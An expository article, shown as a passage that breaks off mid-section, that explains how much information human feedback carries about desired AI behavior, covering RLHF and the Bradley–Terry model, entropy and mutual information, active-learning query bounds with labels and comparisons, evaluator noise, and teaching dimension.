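# How much information comparisons, scores, critiques and demonstrations can carry about desired behavior

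## Human feedback as a message about wanted behavior

In machine learning, human feedback is information that people give an AI system about how they want it to behave. A person may compare two of the system's outputs, score one, point out what is wrong with it, or demonstrate the task. Developers use feedback when nobody can write the wanted behavior as a formula. For example, most people can recognize a clear summary, but few could define one well enough for a computer to check. The evaluator is the person who gives the feedback, and the target is the behavior, rule or reward function that the feedback should convey.

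Human feedback is a message from an evaluator, who has some grasp of the target behavior, to a learning system, which must reconstruct the target from the evaluator's answers alone. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a geologist who can sort rocks into igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic but cannot put that knowledge directly into a student's mind, and so chooses rock samples to show the student. In this example, the samples are a code and the student is the decoder. How much information such a code can carry depends on the form of the answers and on who picks the questions.

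### How training uses feedback

The simplest use of feedback is imitation. An evaluator writes a good answer or performs the task, and developers train the system to reproduce it. A language model does this by learning to predict the example one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this stage, called instruction fine-tuning, as an update on every token.

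Judgments reach the system less directly, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In Lambert's outline, developers start with a language model that can follow a user's questions. They collect people's preferences between its answers and fit a reward function, a rule that assigns a value to each behavior, to those preferences. They then use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, to shift the model toward answers that the function scores highly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the general procedure as a loop of putting questions to the evaluator, refitting the reward function to all their answers so far, and training the system against it. The evaluator judges only a sample of the system's behavior, so the fitted function has to predict their judgments of the rest.

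Developers of current language models combine both routes with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer. The signal still comes from human judgment on tasks where no such check exists.

To get from judgments to a reward function, a developer needs an assumption about how people answer. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which the chance of preferring item A to item B depends only on the difference between their rewards, r(A) and r(B):

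P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If A and B have equal rewards, the evaluator prefers A with probability one half. If A's reward is higher by 1, the evaluator prefers A about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. Fitting the model means finding the reward function that makes the recorded preferences most probable. The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward does not change the predictions, and comparisons cannot determine where zero lies. The model also idealizes people. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* that preferences drift during and after labeling, depend on framing, and can be circular when the choices are complex.

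Other forms of feedback can train the same kind of reward model. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) used scores by training the model to predict rewards close to them. They treated each correction as a comparison in which the corrected behavior is preferred to the original, and each demonstration as one in which the demonstrated behavior is preferred to random behavior. Corrections and demonstrations can carry more information than an ordinary comparison because the evaluator supplies the preferred behavior as well as the preference.

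### The answers each form allows

For counting purposes, the forms of feedback differ in the set of answers the evaluator can give. In a comparison, the evaluator picks the better of two items, so there are two possible answers, or three if ties are allowed. A ranking extends this to an order among several items. A score is a number given to a single item, for instance from 1 to 10. A label is the smallest judgment of a single item, a yes-or-no verdict like the thumbs-up button under a chatbot's reply.

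In a critique, the evaluator says what is wrong with an output, or where. The answer set can be small, as when the evaluator marks the first faulty step in a solution, or practically unlimited, as when the evaluator writes a paragraph. A correction also supplies the fix. Kaufmann and colleagues use "critique" differently, for feedback on a single behavior that is often just a good-or-bad verdict, which is a label. A demonstration is an example of the task done as wanted, and its answer set contains every possible performance of the task. Metz and colleagues note that a demonstration, unlike a correction, starts from the task alone rather than from something the system did.

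In practice, narrow forms of feedback dominate. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, call pairwise comparison "just a very limited way to provide feedback" and argue for a wider range. They also note that although people benefit from expressive feedback, a training algorithm needs input that it can turn into an update. A free-form remark is harder to turn into an update than a choice between A and B.

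### Bits, entropy and mutual information

Information theory supplies a common unit for such different answers. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. For answers with unequal chances, the measure is entropy, the average surprise:

H = sum over all possible answers of p × log2(1/p)

where p is the probability of each answer. A yes-or-no answer that the learner can predict with 90% confidence has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and at 99% confidence it has 0.08. Entropy is greatest when all k possible answers are equally likely, and then it equals log2 k. That is the ceiling for any answer with k possible values.

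Entropy measures how unpredictable an answer is, which is different from how much it reveals about the target. A coin flip has one full bit of entropy and reveals nothing about what anyone wants. The quantity that matters for feedback is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about the target once the learner has the answer:

I(target; answer) = H(target) − H(target given answer) = H(answer) − H(answer given target)

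The second version of the formula is more useful for designing questions. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, used it to select questions for a robot that had to learn a person's preferences. The first term, H(answer), is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The subtracted term is the person's uncertainty when answering, given what they want. A good question has a large first term and a small second one, because the robot cannot guess the answer but the person can give it easily.

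Bıyık and colleagues give the example of learning how fast a person wants a robot to reach for a plate, somewhere between 0 and 10 meters per second. Asking whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better would halve the range if the person could tell those speeds apart. Nobody can, so the answer is close to random. An earlier method of picking questions, volume removal, did not guard against such questions. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a question offering identical options gets the best possible value under that method, although the answer carries no information. Such a question ranks last when the criterion is mutual information. In their simulations, using mutual information led to faster learning, and people in the user study found the questions easier.

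The same arithmetic applies to the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose the learner thinks it equally likely that A beats B by 1 unit of reward or that B beats A by 1. The learner then cannot predict the answer, so H(answer) is 1 bit. But the evaluator picks the better item only 73% of the time, which leaves 0.84 bits of noise, so the comparison conveys 0.16 bits. With a difference of 3 units, it conveys 0.72 bits. Comparisons between items with similar rewards therefore convey little, and even less if the evaluator overlooks the difference.

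### The counting bound

Ceilings on single answers translate into a minimum number of answers. Let the hypothesis class, the set of targets that the learner considers possible before any feedback, contain N targets, and let every answer take one of k values. After n answers the learner has seen one of at most k × k × … × k = k^n different sequences. A learner that always ends up with the right target needs at least one sequence for each target, because a sequence that fits two targets leaves the learner guessing between them. So k^n must be at least N, and taking logarithms gives

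n ≥ log N / log k

The argument holds even if the learner chooses each question based on earlier answers, because this changes which sequences occur but not how many are possible.

If there are N = 2^20 (1,048,576) possible targets, the learner needs at least 20 yes-or-no answers (k = 2). With scores on a ten-point scale, the minimum is seven, because six scores allow only 1,000,000 sequences, slightly fewer than the number of targets. The table gives the ceiling and the minimum for several forms of feedback.

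| Form of answer | Possible answers | Ceiling in bits | Fewest answers for 2^20 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label, or comparison without ties | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| Comparison with a tie option | 3 | 1.6 | 13 |
| Score from 1 to 10 | 10 | 3.3 | 7 |
| Ranking of four items | 24 | 4.6 | 5 |
| Critique marking the first wrong step out of 50, or none | 51 | 5.7 | 4 |
| Demonstration of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 10^250 | 830 | 1 |

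A ranking of four items can carry at most about 4.6 bits (log2 24), less than the 6 bits that six independent pairwise comparisons could carry. The six comparisons in a ranking aren't independent. If an evaluator puts A above B and B above C, then A must also be above C, so only 24 of the 64 conceivable patterns are consistent orders.

Sometimes no set of questions can reach this lower bound. For sorting 13 items by comparisons, the counting bound is 33, but the true minimum is 34. Noise raises the number of comparisons needed much further. If every comparison conveyed 0.16 bits, as in the close call above, 20 bits would take at least 125 comparisons.

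### Why a high ceiling may mean little

A 50-token demonstration would carry the full 830 bits only if every string of 50 tokens were equally likely. Most such strings are gibberish, and grammar and topic make much of any sentence predictable. If a trained language model can predict the evaluator's text well enough that each token carries 1 bit of surprise on average, the demonstration has 50 bits of entropy, and some of those bits reflect word choices the evaluator did not care about. An answer also cannot remove more uncertainty than the learner has. With 2^20 equally likely targets, a demonstration of any length conveys at most 20 bits about which one is right.

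*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) states that each comparison provides at most 1 bit of information, and that this amount should decrease as learning proceeds because a learner with a better estimate of the reward function can predict more of the answers. Kaufmann and colleagues link the low information content of comparisons to causal confusion, in which the fitted reward function assigns value to a feature that merely accompanied the preferred behavior.

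Upper limits on how much information feedback can carry are also a poor guide to which training method will work. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) contrasts imitation, which gives a language model a signal on every token, with reinforcement learning, which gives it a single number after an output that may be hundreds of thousands of tokens long. By a naive count of bits, reinforcement learning should hardly work, and the essay treats its success as a puzzle. Part of the explanation may be that this count weights every bit equally, whether or not it is relevant to the target behavior.

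### Bits per answer, answers per target, time per answer

Claims that one form of feedback is "more informative" than another can refer to any of three measures, and a form can do well on one and badly on another. The first is bits per answer, the mutual information between one answer and the target. The second is the number of answers the learner needs to single out the target, which also depends on the hypothesis class and the choice of questions. The third is the time the evaluator spends on each answer.

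Kaufmann and colleagues observe that a ranking can provide more information than a single comparison but takes the evaluator more mental effort. If reading takes most of the evaluator's time, a ranking of four outputs can carry at most 1.15 bits per output read, against 0.5 for a comparison of two. The advantage shrinks if the evaluator needs a long time to order the middle places, and grows if all four outputs concern one long document that the evaluator has to read only once.

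Demonstrations can carry by far the most information, but the evaluator must be able to do the task. A core reason for collecting preferences, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. Many developers therefore train a system on demonstrations first and then refine it with comparisons.

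Bıyık and colleagues scored each question by its expected information minus a penalty for the evaluator's time. The robot stopped asking once the penalty exceeded the expected information for even the best remaining question. A related measure is oversight bandwidth, the information about the target that passes from evaluators into training per hour of human time. If an evaluator makes 30 comparisons an hour and each conveys half a bit, the bandwidth is 15 bits an hour. If longer outputs double the time each comparison takes, the bandwidth falls to 7.5 bits an hour, even though each comparison still conveys half a bit.

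Some of the information evaluators provide never reaches training. In early work on Anthropic's Claude models, people marked their preference on an eight-point scale, which can hold 3 bits. The developers then reduced each answer to a choice of A or B, which holds 1 bit. Lambert also describes a typical six-week contract for preference data, which costs about $500,000, and says the buyer should expect to throw out a large share of the early batches for poor quality.

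### Who chooses the questions

The number of answers needed to identify a target behavior depends heavily on who or what picks the questions. In much of RLHF, developers don't pick questions with the target in mind. They use whatever behavior the system produced during training, often pairing examples at random. The learner, or a teacher who knows the target, can choose the questions instead.

Zhu and colleagues compare these arrangements on a simple target, a cutoff somewhere between 0 and 1. Numbers at or above the cutoff get the label "yes" and the rest get "no", and the learner must locate the cutoff to within 0.001. With random examples it needs about 1,000, because n random points lie about 1/n apart and the cutoff could be anywhere between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes". A learner that chooses its own questions needs only about 10, because it can halve the remaining interval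 each time by asking about the midpoint. For more complex targets, the reduction depends on the hypothesis class and on whether the learner may also ask for comparisons. Theorists use a number called the inference dimension to describe part of that dependence.

A teacher who knows the cutoff can convey it to any required precision with two examples, one just below it and one just above. The two yes-or-no labels hold only 2 bits, but the teacher also chooses the two numbers, and their positions carry nearly all of the message. This is consistent with the counting bound because, when a teacher selects the examples, k has to count every example the teacher could have shown, along with its label. The smallest number of examples that singles out a target is its teaching dimension.

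Teaching with so few examples requires the teacher to know how the learner draws conclusions. In another of Zhu and colleagues' examples, the teacher can convey the slope of a line through the origin with a single point on the line if the learner uses ordinary least squares. From the same point, a learner that uses ridge regression, which pulls estimates toward zero, would infer too shallow a slope, so the teacher has to place the point off the line to compensate. Human teachers may well not find the best examples unaided, so Zhu and colleagues propose that the machine explain the method with the analogy of teaching a cutoff of 0.3 by showing a negative example at 0.29 and a positive one at 0.31.

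## How many labels and comparisons a learner needs when it chooses the questions

Label complexity, or query complexity, is the number of answers a learner needs when it chooses the questions. In the usual setting, pool-based active learning, the learner starts with a pool of n unlabeled items and asks an evaluator questions about them. Collecting items takes very little effort compared with getting answers, so theorists count only the answers. Most of the results below assume that the evaluator never makes a mistake and that the target belongs to the hypothesis class.

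The learner's goal is usually to find the labels of all n items, which also determines how accurately it can label new ones. To mislabel at most a fraction ε of new items, it needs correct labels for a random sample whose size is proportional to 1/ε. If it can find n labels with about log n answers, it can reach error ε with about log(1/ε) answers. If it has to ask about all n items, it needs about 1/ε answers, so choosing the questions has no advantage over labeling random items. Logarithms here are to base 2.

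### Binary search and its limits

As in the earlier cutoff example, a learner can find a cutoff on a line by binary search, which repeatedly halves the remaining range. In a pool of n items, this takes at most log n + 2 labels, or 22 for a million items. Two of the labels are for the smallest and largest items, and about log n are for the halving.

Most targets depend on more than one feature. If an evaluator cares about an answer's accuracy and brevity, each answer is a point in a plane, and in the simplest target the acceptable answers are those on one side of a straight line. This region is called a half-plane, or a half-space if there are more than two features.

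A learner that chooses which items to ask about can still need a label for every item if labels are all it gets. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) explains this by placing n items on a convex curve, such as a circle. A straight line can separate any one item from all the others, so the target might accept exactly one item or none. If the learner asks about an item and the evaluator answers "no", that rules out only one of these n + 1 targets. In the worst case, the learner has to ask about every item.

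The counting bound is far lower. A straight line can label n items on a circle in only n² − n + 2 ways, so for a million items, 40 answers would be enough if the learner could ask any yes-or-no question. Learning from labels takes many more questions because the answers are predictable. If the million and one targets above are equally likely, the next label is almost certain to be "no", so learning it conveys only about 0.00002 bits on average.

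The star number measures how severe this problem is for a hypothesis class. It is the largest number of items that can be chosen so that, for some target, each item has a rival target that labels only that item differently. For cutoffs the star number is 2, because only the items just below and just above the cutoff have such rivals. For half-planes it is infinite, because any number of items can be placed on a circle and a line can separate any one of them from the rest. As Wang and Dughmi recount, Hanneke and Yang proved in 2015 that labels from a pool give the log(1/ε) rate exactly when the star number is finite. Otherwise the worst case takes on the order of 1/ε labels.

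One remedy is to use a smaller hypothesis class. *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* (2025) restricts the directions the boundary can take. If the target is a cutoff on one of d features and the learner doesn't know which one, on the order of d + log n labels are enough.

### Adding comparisons

Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017), in *Active classification with comparison queries*, also studied half-planes, but let the learner ask for comparisons as well as labels. They assume every item x has a value f(x). Its label is "yes" if f(x) is at least zero, and a comparison shows which of two items has the higher value. With films, for instance, a label is whether someone liked a film, and a comparison is which of two they liked more. For a half-plane, f increases steadily with distance from the boundary on the acceptable side and is negative on the other side.

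On the circle, a learner that uses both comparisons and labels needs some 60 answers for a pool of a million items, where labels alone could take a million. The value f peaks at one point of the circle and falls off evenly in both directions. If the evaluator prefers an item to the one directly opposite, the peak must lie in the half of the circle centered on the preferred item. The learner can then halve that range by comparing two items equally far from its middle, one on each side. Repeating this step finds the best item with about 20 comparisons. The acceptable items, if there are any, form an unbroken stretch around the best one, and binary search finds its two ends with about 40 labels.

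For items scattered anywhere in the plane, Kane and colleagues give an algorithm that repeats five steps:

1. Draw 30 items at random from those whose labels are still unknown.
2. Ask for the label of each one.
3. Use at most 30 comparisons to find q, the acceptable item closest to the boundary, and v, the unacceptable item closest to it.
4. Draw the smallest convex polygon around the acceptable items in the sample. The item q is one of its corners. Extend the two edges that meet at q without limit, so that they enclose a cone, and label every pool item in that cone "yes". Do the same at v and label the items in its cone "no".
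5. Go back to step 1 with the items that remain.

The labels in step 4 must be correct. Let p and r be the corners next to q. Both have values at least as high as q's, and f changes at a constant rate along any straight line, so moving from q in the direction of p or of r never lowers f. The learner can reach any point in the cone from q by moving some distance in the first direction and then some distance in the second, so every item there has a value at least as high as q's and is on the acceptable side.

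The cones probably also contain much of the pool, because six items fix their position and the other 24 randomly drawn items lie inside them too. Kane and colleagues show that with probability at least one half, a round labels at least half of the remaining items. Each halving therefore takes two rounds on average. A pool of a million items needs about 20 halvings, so the learner should expect about 40 rounds of at most 60 questions each, or at most about 2,400 answers. For a billion items, the figure rises only to about 3,600.

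A comparison, like a label, can convey at most one bit, so the saving comes from asking questions whose answers are harder to predict. On the circle, the learner can't guess which of two opposite items the evaluator will prefer, so the answer conveys a full bit. The million labels it would otherwise ask for convey only about 20 bits in total.

### Inference dimension

Kane and colleagues generalize the algorithm with a number they call the inference dimension. It is the smallest k such that, for any target and any k items, the label of at least one item follows from the labels of the other items and the comparisons among them.

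For cutoffs on a line, k is 3 even without comparisons. If three items share a label, the middle one's label follows from the outer two. Otherwise, the middle item shares a label with one of its neighbors, and that neighbor's label follows from the other two.

For half-planes, k is 5, and a short argument shows that it is at most 7. Among any seven items, at least four have the same label, say "yes". Seen from the one with the lowest value of f, the other three lie in directions in which f doesn't fall. These directions fit within a half-turn, so the middle item lies in the cone between the other two. The middle item's label then follows, as in step 4 of the algorithm.

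A finite k limits the number of answers the learner needs for a pool of any size. Suppose the learner knows all the labels and comparisons for 4k randomly drawn items, and then draws one more. In any group of at least k of these 4k + 1 items, one item has a label that follows from the labels and comparisons of the others. The learner can set that item aside and repeat the step with the items left, at least 3k + 1 times in all. The newly drawn item is as likely as any other to be set aside, so the learner can infer its label with probability at least 3/4. A sample of 4k items therefore reveals, on average, at least three quarters of the labels in the pool. The learner then draws a new sample from the items still unlabeled, and the number of rounds grows with log n. Sorting each sample takes on the order of k log k comparisons, so the total is O(k log k log n), where O(·) means "at most a fixed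 multiple of".

Kane and colleagues also prove that when the inference dimension is greater than k, a learner needs Ω(k) answers, meaning at least a fixed multiple of k. In that case, there are k items and a target such that any one item's label could flip without changing any answer about the other items. The learner therefore has to include every item in some question. Each comparison involves only two items, so the learner needs at least k/2 answers.

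Together, the two bounds imply that the learner needs on the order of log(1/ε) answers if the inference dimension is finite and, in the worst case, on the order of 1/ε if it is infinite, because the lower bound then applies for every k. No hypothesis class has a worst case in between, such as the square root of 1/ε.

### Why comparisons can fail with three features

With three features instead of two, the inference dimension of half-spaces is infinite, and comparisons can be useless. Kane and colleagues prove this by constructing many half-spaces that order the items in practically the same way. Item j has the three features M^j, j·M^j and j²·M^j, where M is a large number. Under target i, its value is

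f_i(j) = M^j × (1 − 2(j − i)²)

This is a weighted sum of the three features, with weights 1 − 2i², 4i and −2, so each target is a half-space. The bracket equals 1 if j = i and is negative otherwise. Target i therefore accepts only item i, and target 0 accepts nothing. The table shows the values for three items and M = 20.

| Target | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept nothing | −20 | −2,800 | −136,000 |
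| Accept only item 1 | 20 | −400 | −56,000 |
| Accept only item 2 | −20 | 400 | −8,000 |
| Accept only item 3 | −140 | −400 | 8,000 |

M^j grows fast enough to outweigh the bracket, so among rejected items the one with the lower number always has the higher value. The learner can therefore predict the answer to any comparison between two rejected items. Only a comparison that includes the accepted item can give it new information, but the learner doesn't know which item that is, so it has to search the pool as it would with labels, except that it can check two items at a time.

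### When the saving returns

The construction needs extremely precise data. M must be greater than 7 for the order to hold, so with a million items, the last item's features have more than 800,000 digits. Kane and colleagues prove that limited precision restores the saving. If each of d features is a whole number from 0 to N, the inference dimension is at most 16d log(4Nd), which grows slowly with N.

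A clear example is the set of all 2^d items described by d yes-or-no features, labeled by an unknown half-space. A learner that can ask only for labels needs exponentially many answers in d to find every item's label. If it can also ask for comparisons, it needs on the order of d² answers, apart from logarithmic factors. The counting bound is also on the order of d², so no other set of yes-or-no questions could do much better.

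A margin, which is a gap between the boundary and the nearest items, has a similar effect. Let η be the distance from the boundary to the nearest item divided by the distance to the farthest. The learner then needs on the order of d log(1/η) log n answers, again apart from smaller factors. Because this number grows only with the logarithm of 1/η, even a tiny margin helps. But a wide margin alone is not enough. Kane and colleagues construct n items with n + 1 features and a margin of at least 1/8 for which the learner still needs on the order of n answers. Each item has a feature of its own, so the learner can't infer anything about it from answers about the others. These bounds guarantee a saving only when the pool is much larger than the number of features.

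Neither condition is needed if the data are well-behaved enough. Hopkins, Kane and Lovett (2020), in *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers*, studied items spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. A learner that chooses its questions but can ask only for labels needs at least on the order of (1/ε)^((d−1)/(d+1)) answers, which is the cube root of 1/ε with two features and close to 1/ε with many. A learner that gets both labels and comparisons, but only for randomly drawn items, needs on the order of 1/ε items. If it can also choose its questions, about d log(1/ε) answers are enough. This last result holds for all log-concave distributions, which include the bell curve, provided the learner knows the distribution or the data have a standard center and scale. In most RLHF, developers use comparisons but don't let the learner choose the questions, so they miss this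 gain in efficiency.

### Other questions an evaluator could answer

The definition of inference dimension does not depend on comparisons, and theorists have looked for other questions that people could plausibly answer. In *Active Learning Polynomial Threshold Functions*, Ben-Eliezer, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) studied targets that accept an item when a polynomial p of a single feature is positive. If p is quadratic, the acceptable items can form a short interval anywhere on the line, so labels alone fail in the same way as on the circle. To fix this, they use derivative queries, which ask whether p is rising or falling at an item. For example, a doctor might be asked whether a patient is recovering or getting sicker.

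For a quadratic, the derivative changes sign only once, so binary search finds the turning point. On each side of it, p only rises or only falls, and one more binary search per side finds where the labels change. A million items take about 60 answers. For a polynomial of degree d, the learner starts with the highest derivative and works down, which takes O(d³ log n) answers. If any derivative up to order d − 1 is unavailable, the number of answers needed returns to the order of n. With two features, derivative queries do not work, even for quadratics.

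In *Active Learning with Simple Questions*, Kontonis, Ma and Tzamos (2024) let the learner ask whether all the items in a region have a given label. To learn a half-plane, the learner draws two lines that divide the pool into four equal parts. The boundary can pass through at most three of them, so at least one part has a uniform label. The learner can find that part with at most eight questions, two for each part, and then repeats the process on the remaining three quarters of the pool. For a million items, this takes about 49 rounds and 390 yes-or-no answers, far fewer than the 2,400 above.

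The number of answers doesn't measure the evaluator's work, however. The first question concerns 250,000 items, and an evaluator who had to look at each of them would save no time. Region questions help when a person can judge a whole region from its description. Kontonis and colleagues therefore also measure the regions' complexity by their VC dimension, which is the largest number of items that a class can label in every possible combination. For any hypothesis class of VC dimension d, regions of VC dimension at most 6d are enough to find all labels with O(d log n) answers. For some classes, limiting the regions to a VC dimension of at most (d − 2)/3 raises the number of answers needed to a power of n.

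*Bounded Memory Active Learning through Enriched Queries* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2021) adds two more questions. The first applies when the target accepts an item only if every feature falls within an acceptable range. When the evaluator rejects an item, the learner asks why, and the evaluator names one feature that is out of range and says whether it is too high or too low. In the paper's example, a chef asks a picky customer what was wrong with a dish and hears that the meat was overcooked. The second question is for decision trees, which sort items into groups through a series of cutoffs. The learner asks whether two items belong in the same group.

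| Question added to labels | Target | Order of the number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two items is better? | Half-plane | log n |
| Is the value rising or falling here? | Polynomial of degree d in one feature | d³ log n |
| Do all items in this region have this label? | Any class of VC dimension d | d log n |
| Which feature is wrong, and in which direction? | Acceptable range for each of d features | d log(1/ε) |
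| Do these two items belong to the same group? | Decision tree with d features and s groups | d s² log(1/ε) |

The added question in each row fits the structure of the target. A developer has to know that structure before choosing the question, and nobody knows it for a target such as "a helpful answer".

### Questions about invented items

A learner could also invent items instead of taking them from a pool, and ask for their labels. Theorists call such a request a membership query. For half-spaces, membership queries restore the log(1/ε) rate with labels alone, whatever the distribution of the data. When the data lie on a circle, the learner can locate the boundary directly by asking about points inside and outside the circle. Membership queries do not help with every target. If the acceptable items form an interval on a line, the interval can be too short for any invented item to hit.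 According to Wang and Dughmi, no known quantity characterizes how many membership queries a learner needs, as the star number does for labels from a pool.

In practice, people may be unable to judge items the learner invents. Kane and colleagues cite a 1992 experiment by Lang and Baum in which questions about such items worked poorly with human evaluators, possibly because many of the items looked like noise. They suggest using a generative model to produce items that make sense. Language models now do this routinely and can write as many candidate outputs as a developer needs.

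Recent results are mixed on whether choosing from a large enough pool of examples can replace inventing new ones. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) shows that when the data follow a bell curve and the boundary can be in any position, choosing which examples in a pool to label has little advantage over labeling at random unless the pool is exponentially large.

Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, considers boundaries that pass through the origin, so that only an item's direction matters. A learner choosing from an unlimited pool needs as few labels as one that invents its own items, up to logarithmic factors, under two conditions. First, for every range of directions, some items must fall in that range or in the opposite one. Second, no flat boundary through the origin may contain a positive share of the items. If either condition fails,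 the learner may need on the order of 1/ε labels even with an unlimited pool. If both hold, it needs few labels but possibly an enormous pool. With at least three features, for any pool size fixed in advance, some distribution satisfies both conditions and still forces the learner to use 1/ε labels. A language model that generates many outputs in a narrow range of styles could fail the first condition.

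### When the evaluator makes mistakes

The algorithms above treat every answer as certain, so a single wrong answer can make a whole cone of inferred labels unreliable. Repeating the question may not help, because a person who misjudged a pair of items will often misjudge it the same way again. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2020) models this by assuming that a repeated question always gets the same answer.

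They first assume that every answer is right with probability at least 1/2 + λ, a condition known as Massart noise. Their learner compares many items with one another and looks for the order that contradicts the fewest answers. With high probability this order puts no item far from its true place, so items that are far apart in it are in the right order, and the learner draws inferences only from those. The number of answers still grows with log(1/ε), but their bound contains the factor 1/λ^10. If the evaluator's accuracy drops from 90% to 70%, λ falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and the bound rises about a thousandfold. The number of answers needed may rise less, since this is only an upper bound.

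Hopkins and colleagues model the more realistic case in which people err most on close calls. In their model, the chance of a right answer exceeds one half by an amount proportional to the difference in value raised to the power κ − 1. They prove that the exponential saving then disappears in the worst case. The learner needs at least on the order of (1/ε)^(κ−1) answers when κ is between 1 and 2, and 1/ε when κ is 2 or more. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of a right answer to a close comparison is about one half plus a quarter of the difference in reward, which corresponds to κ = 2. If labels near the boundary are equally noisy, the worst case is no better than 1/ε.

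Binary search moves toward the boundary, where the learner is least able to predict the answers and, with noise of this kind, the evaluator is least sure of them. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) observes that exponential savings typically appear only for fairly simple hypothesis classes and favorable noise, such as Massart noise. Comparisons keep one advantage even when noise removes the saving. A learner that uses them can, with high probability, avoid all errors by answering "I don't know" on a small fraction of items. Hopkins and colleagues show that a learner with only labels cannot achieve this with any finite number of them when items are spread around a circle.

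### Comparing candidate answers to the same input

The comparisons above are between items that each have their own label, but developers of language models usually ask people to compare two responses to the same prompt. Yona, Moran and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning with Label Comparisons*, studied a setting closer to this practice. Every input has the same k candidate answers, and the learner must find the best one for each input. It can ask the evaluator which of the k is best, or which of two is better.

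The best of k can convey up to log k bits, but finding it takes a knockout tournament of k − 1 comparisons. Yona and colleagues prove that a learner doesn't need a full tournament for every input when inputs have a single feature and each candidate's value is a linear function of it. Each candidate is then best on at most one stretch of the line and has at most two neighbors. The learner can order the stretches with about 2k log k comparisons and then locate each border by binary search. Apart from logarithmic factors in k, it needs about k log(1/ε) comparisons, compared with k² log(1/ε) if it runs a tournament for every input it queries. The saving is possible because only two candidates are in contention near a border, so the learner could predict most of a tournament's results.

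Asking for comparisons is not always faster than asking for the best answer. A learner that asks for the best needs at least about (k/log k) × log(1/ε) answers, which is smaller than the number of comparisons by a factor of about log k. Asking for the best could take less time overall if an evaluator can pick it in less time than about log k comparisons take, or roughly seven comparisons for 100 candidates. The advantage of comparisons also depends on the learner choosing which ones to ask for. If inputs arrive at random, a learner with two or more candidates per input may need on the order of k/ε inputs even if the evaluator ranks all k candidates every time, which is no better than if the evaluator named only the best.

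Yona and colleagues tested the idea on QuickDraw, a collection of drawings in 345 categories, using a linear model in place of the human evaluator. A learner that compared only neighboring categories needed fewer comparisons than learners that ran tournaments, but the gain was smaller when more pairs of categories were neighbors. The learner also received the list of neighbors from that linear model. A developer working with human evaluators would have to estimate which candidates are neighbors.

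Recent work applies the same idea to reward models. Earlier methods chose the response pairs that should most improve the overall estimate of the reward function, with guarantees for the worst case. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a rule for choosing pairs that needs fewer comparisons when the problem is easier. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) adds that the value of a comparison depends on who answers it, since some evaluators are more consistent than others, and describes methods that choose the conversation and the evaluator together. These methods approximate how much the reward model would learn from an answer, and researchers have not fully established how accurate the approximations are when the reward model is a deep neural network.

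## How few examples a teacher needs when the teacher knows the target

A teacher who knows the target can choose the examples that distinguish it from other candidates, while a learner that chooses its own questions has to find the target by elimination. Teaching complexity is the number of labeled examples such a teacher needs. In most of the models below, the teacher provides all the examples at once, every label is correct, and the learner must identify the target exactly.

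### Teaching dimension

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, introduced the standard measure. A teaching set for a target is a set of labeled examples that fits this target and no other in the hypothesis class. The teaching dimension of a class C is the number of examples that its hardest target needs:

TD(C) = maximum over all targets c in C of the size of the smallest teaching set for c

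Only one target in the hypothesis class fits all the examples in a teaching set, so any learner whose guess agrees with those examples will find that target. The teacher has to know the hypothesis class, but not how the learner chooses among targets that fit.

A teacher who knows the cutoff among n ordered items can convey it with at most two examples (the teaching dimension is 2), whereas a learner using binary search needs about log n answers. *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) used this gap to argue that teaching needs its own theory.

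Knowing the target doesn't always help this much. Take the targets from the circle example that accept exactly one of n items, or none. If the target accepts one, the teacher shows that item. If it accepts none, the teacher has to show all n items, because each "no" rules out only one other target. The teaching dimension is therefore n, so in the worst case the teacher needs as many examples as the learner did.

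Goldman and Kearns point out that no class of |C| targets needs more than |C| − 1 examples, since the teacher can rule out each rival with its own example. This class reaches that maximum, because it has n + 1 targets and needs n examples. Yet removing just one target, "accept nothing", lowers the teaching dimension from n to 1. Goldman and Kearns proved more generally that if a class has a teaching dimension of at least |C| − k, removing one target leaves a class whose teaching dimension is at most k.

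### Learners that expect a helpful teacher

Zilles, Lange and colleagues (2011), in *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning*, observed that a learner can learn from far fewer examples if it assumes the teacher is trying to help. Suppose the teacher shows only one item, labeled "no". If any item were acceptable, a helpful teacher would have shown that item instead, so the learner can conclude that nothing is acceptable. With this assumption, one example is enough for every target in the class.

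Zilles and colleagues built a model of teaching on this kind of reasoning. Its measure, the recursive teaching dimension, comes from a three-step procedure:

1. Find the targets that have the smallest teaching sets in the class, and note the size of those sets.
2. Remove these targets from the class.
3. Repeat with the remaining targets until none are left.

The recursive teaching dimension is the largest teaching-set size recorded in this process. In the class above, the n targets that accept one item have teaching sets of size 1, so they are removed first. The target "accept nothing" is then the only one left, so it needs no examples. The recursive teaching dimension is therefore 1 for every n.

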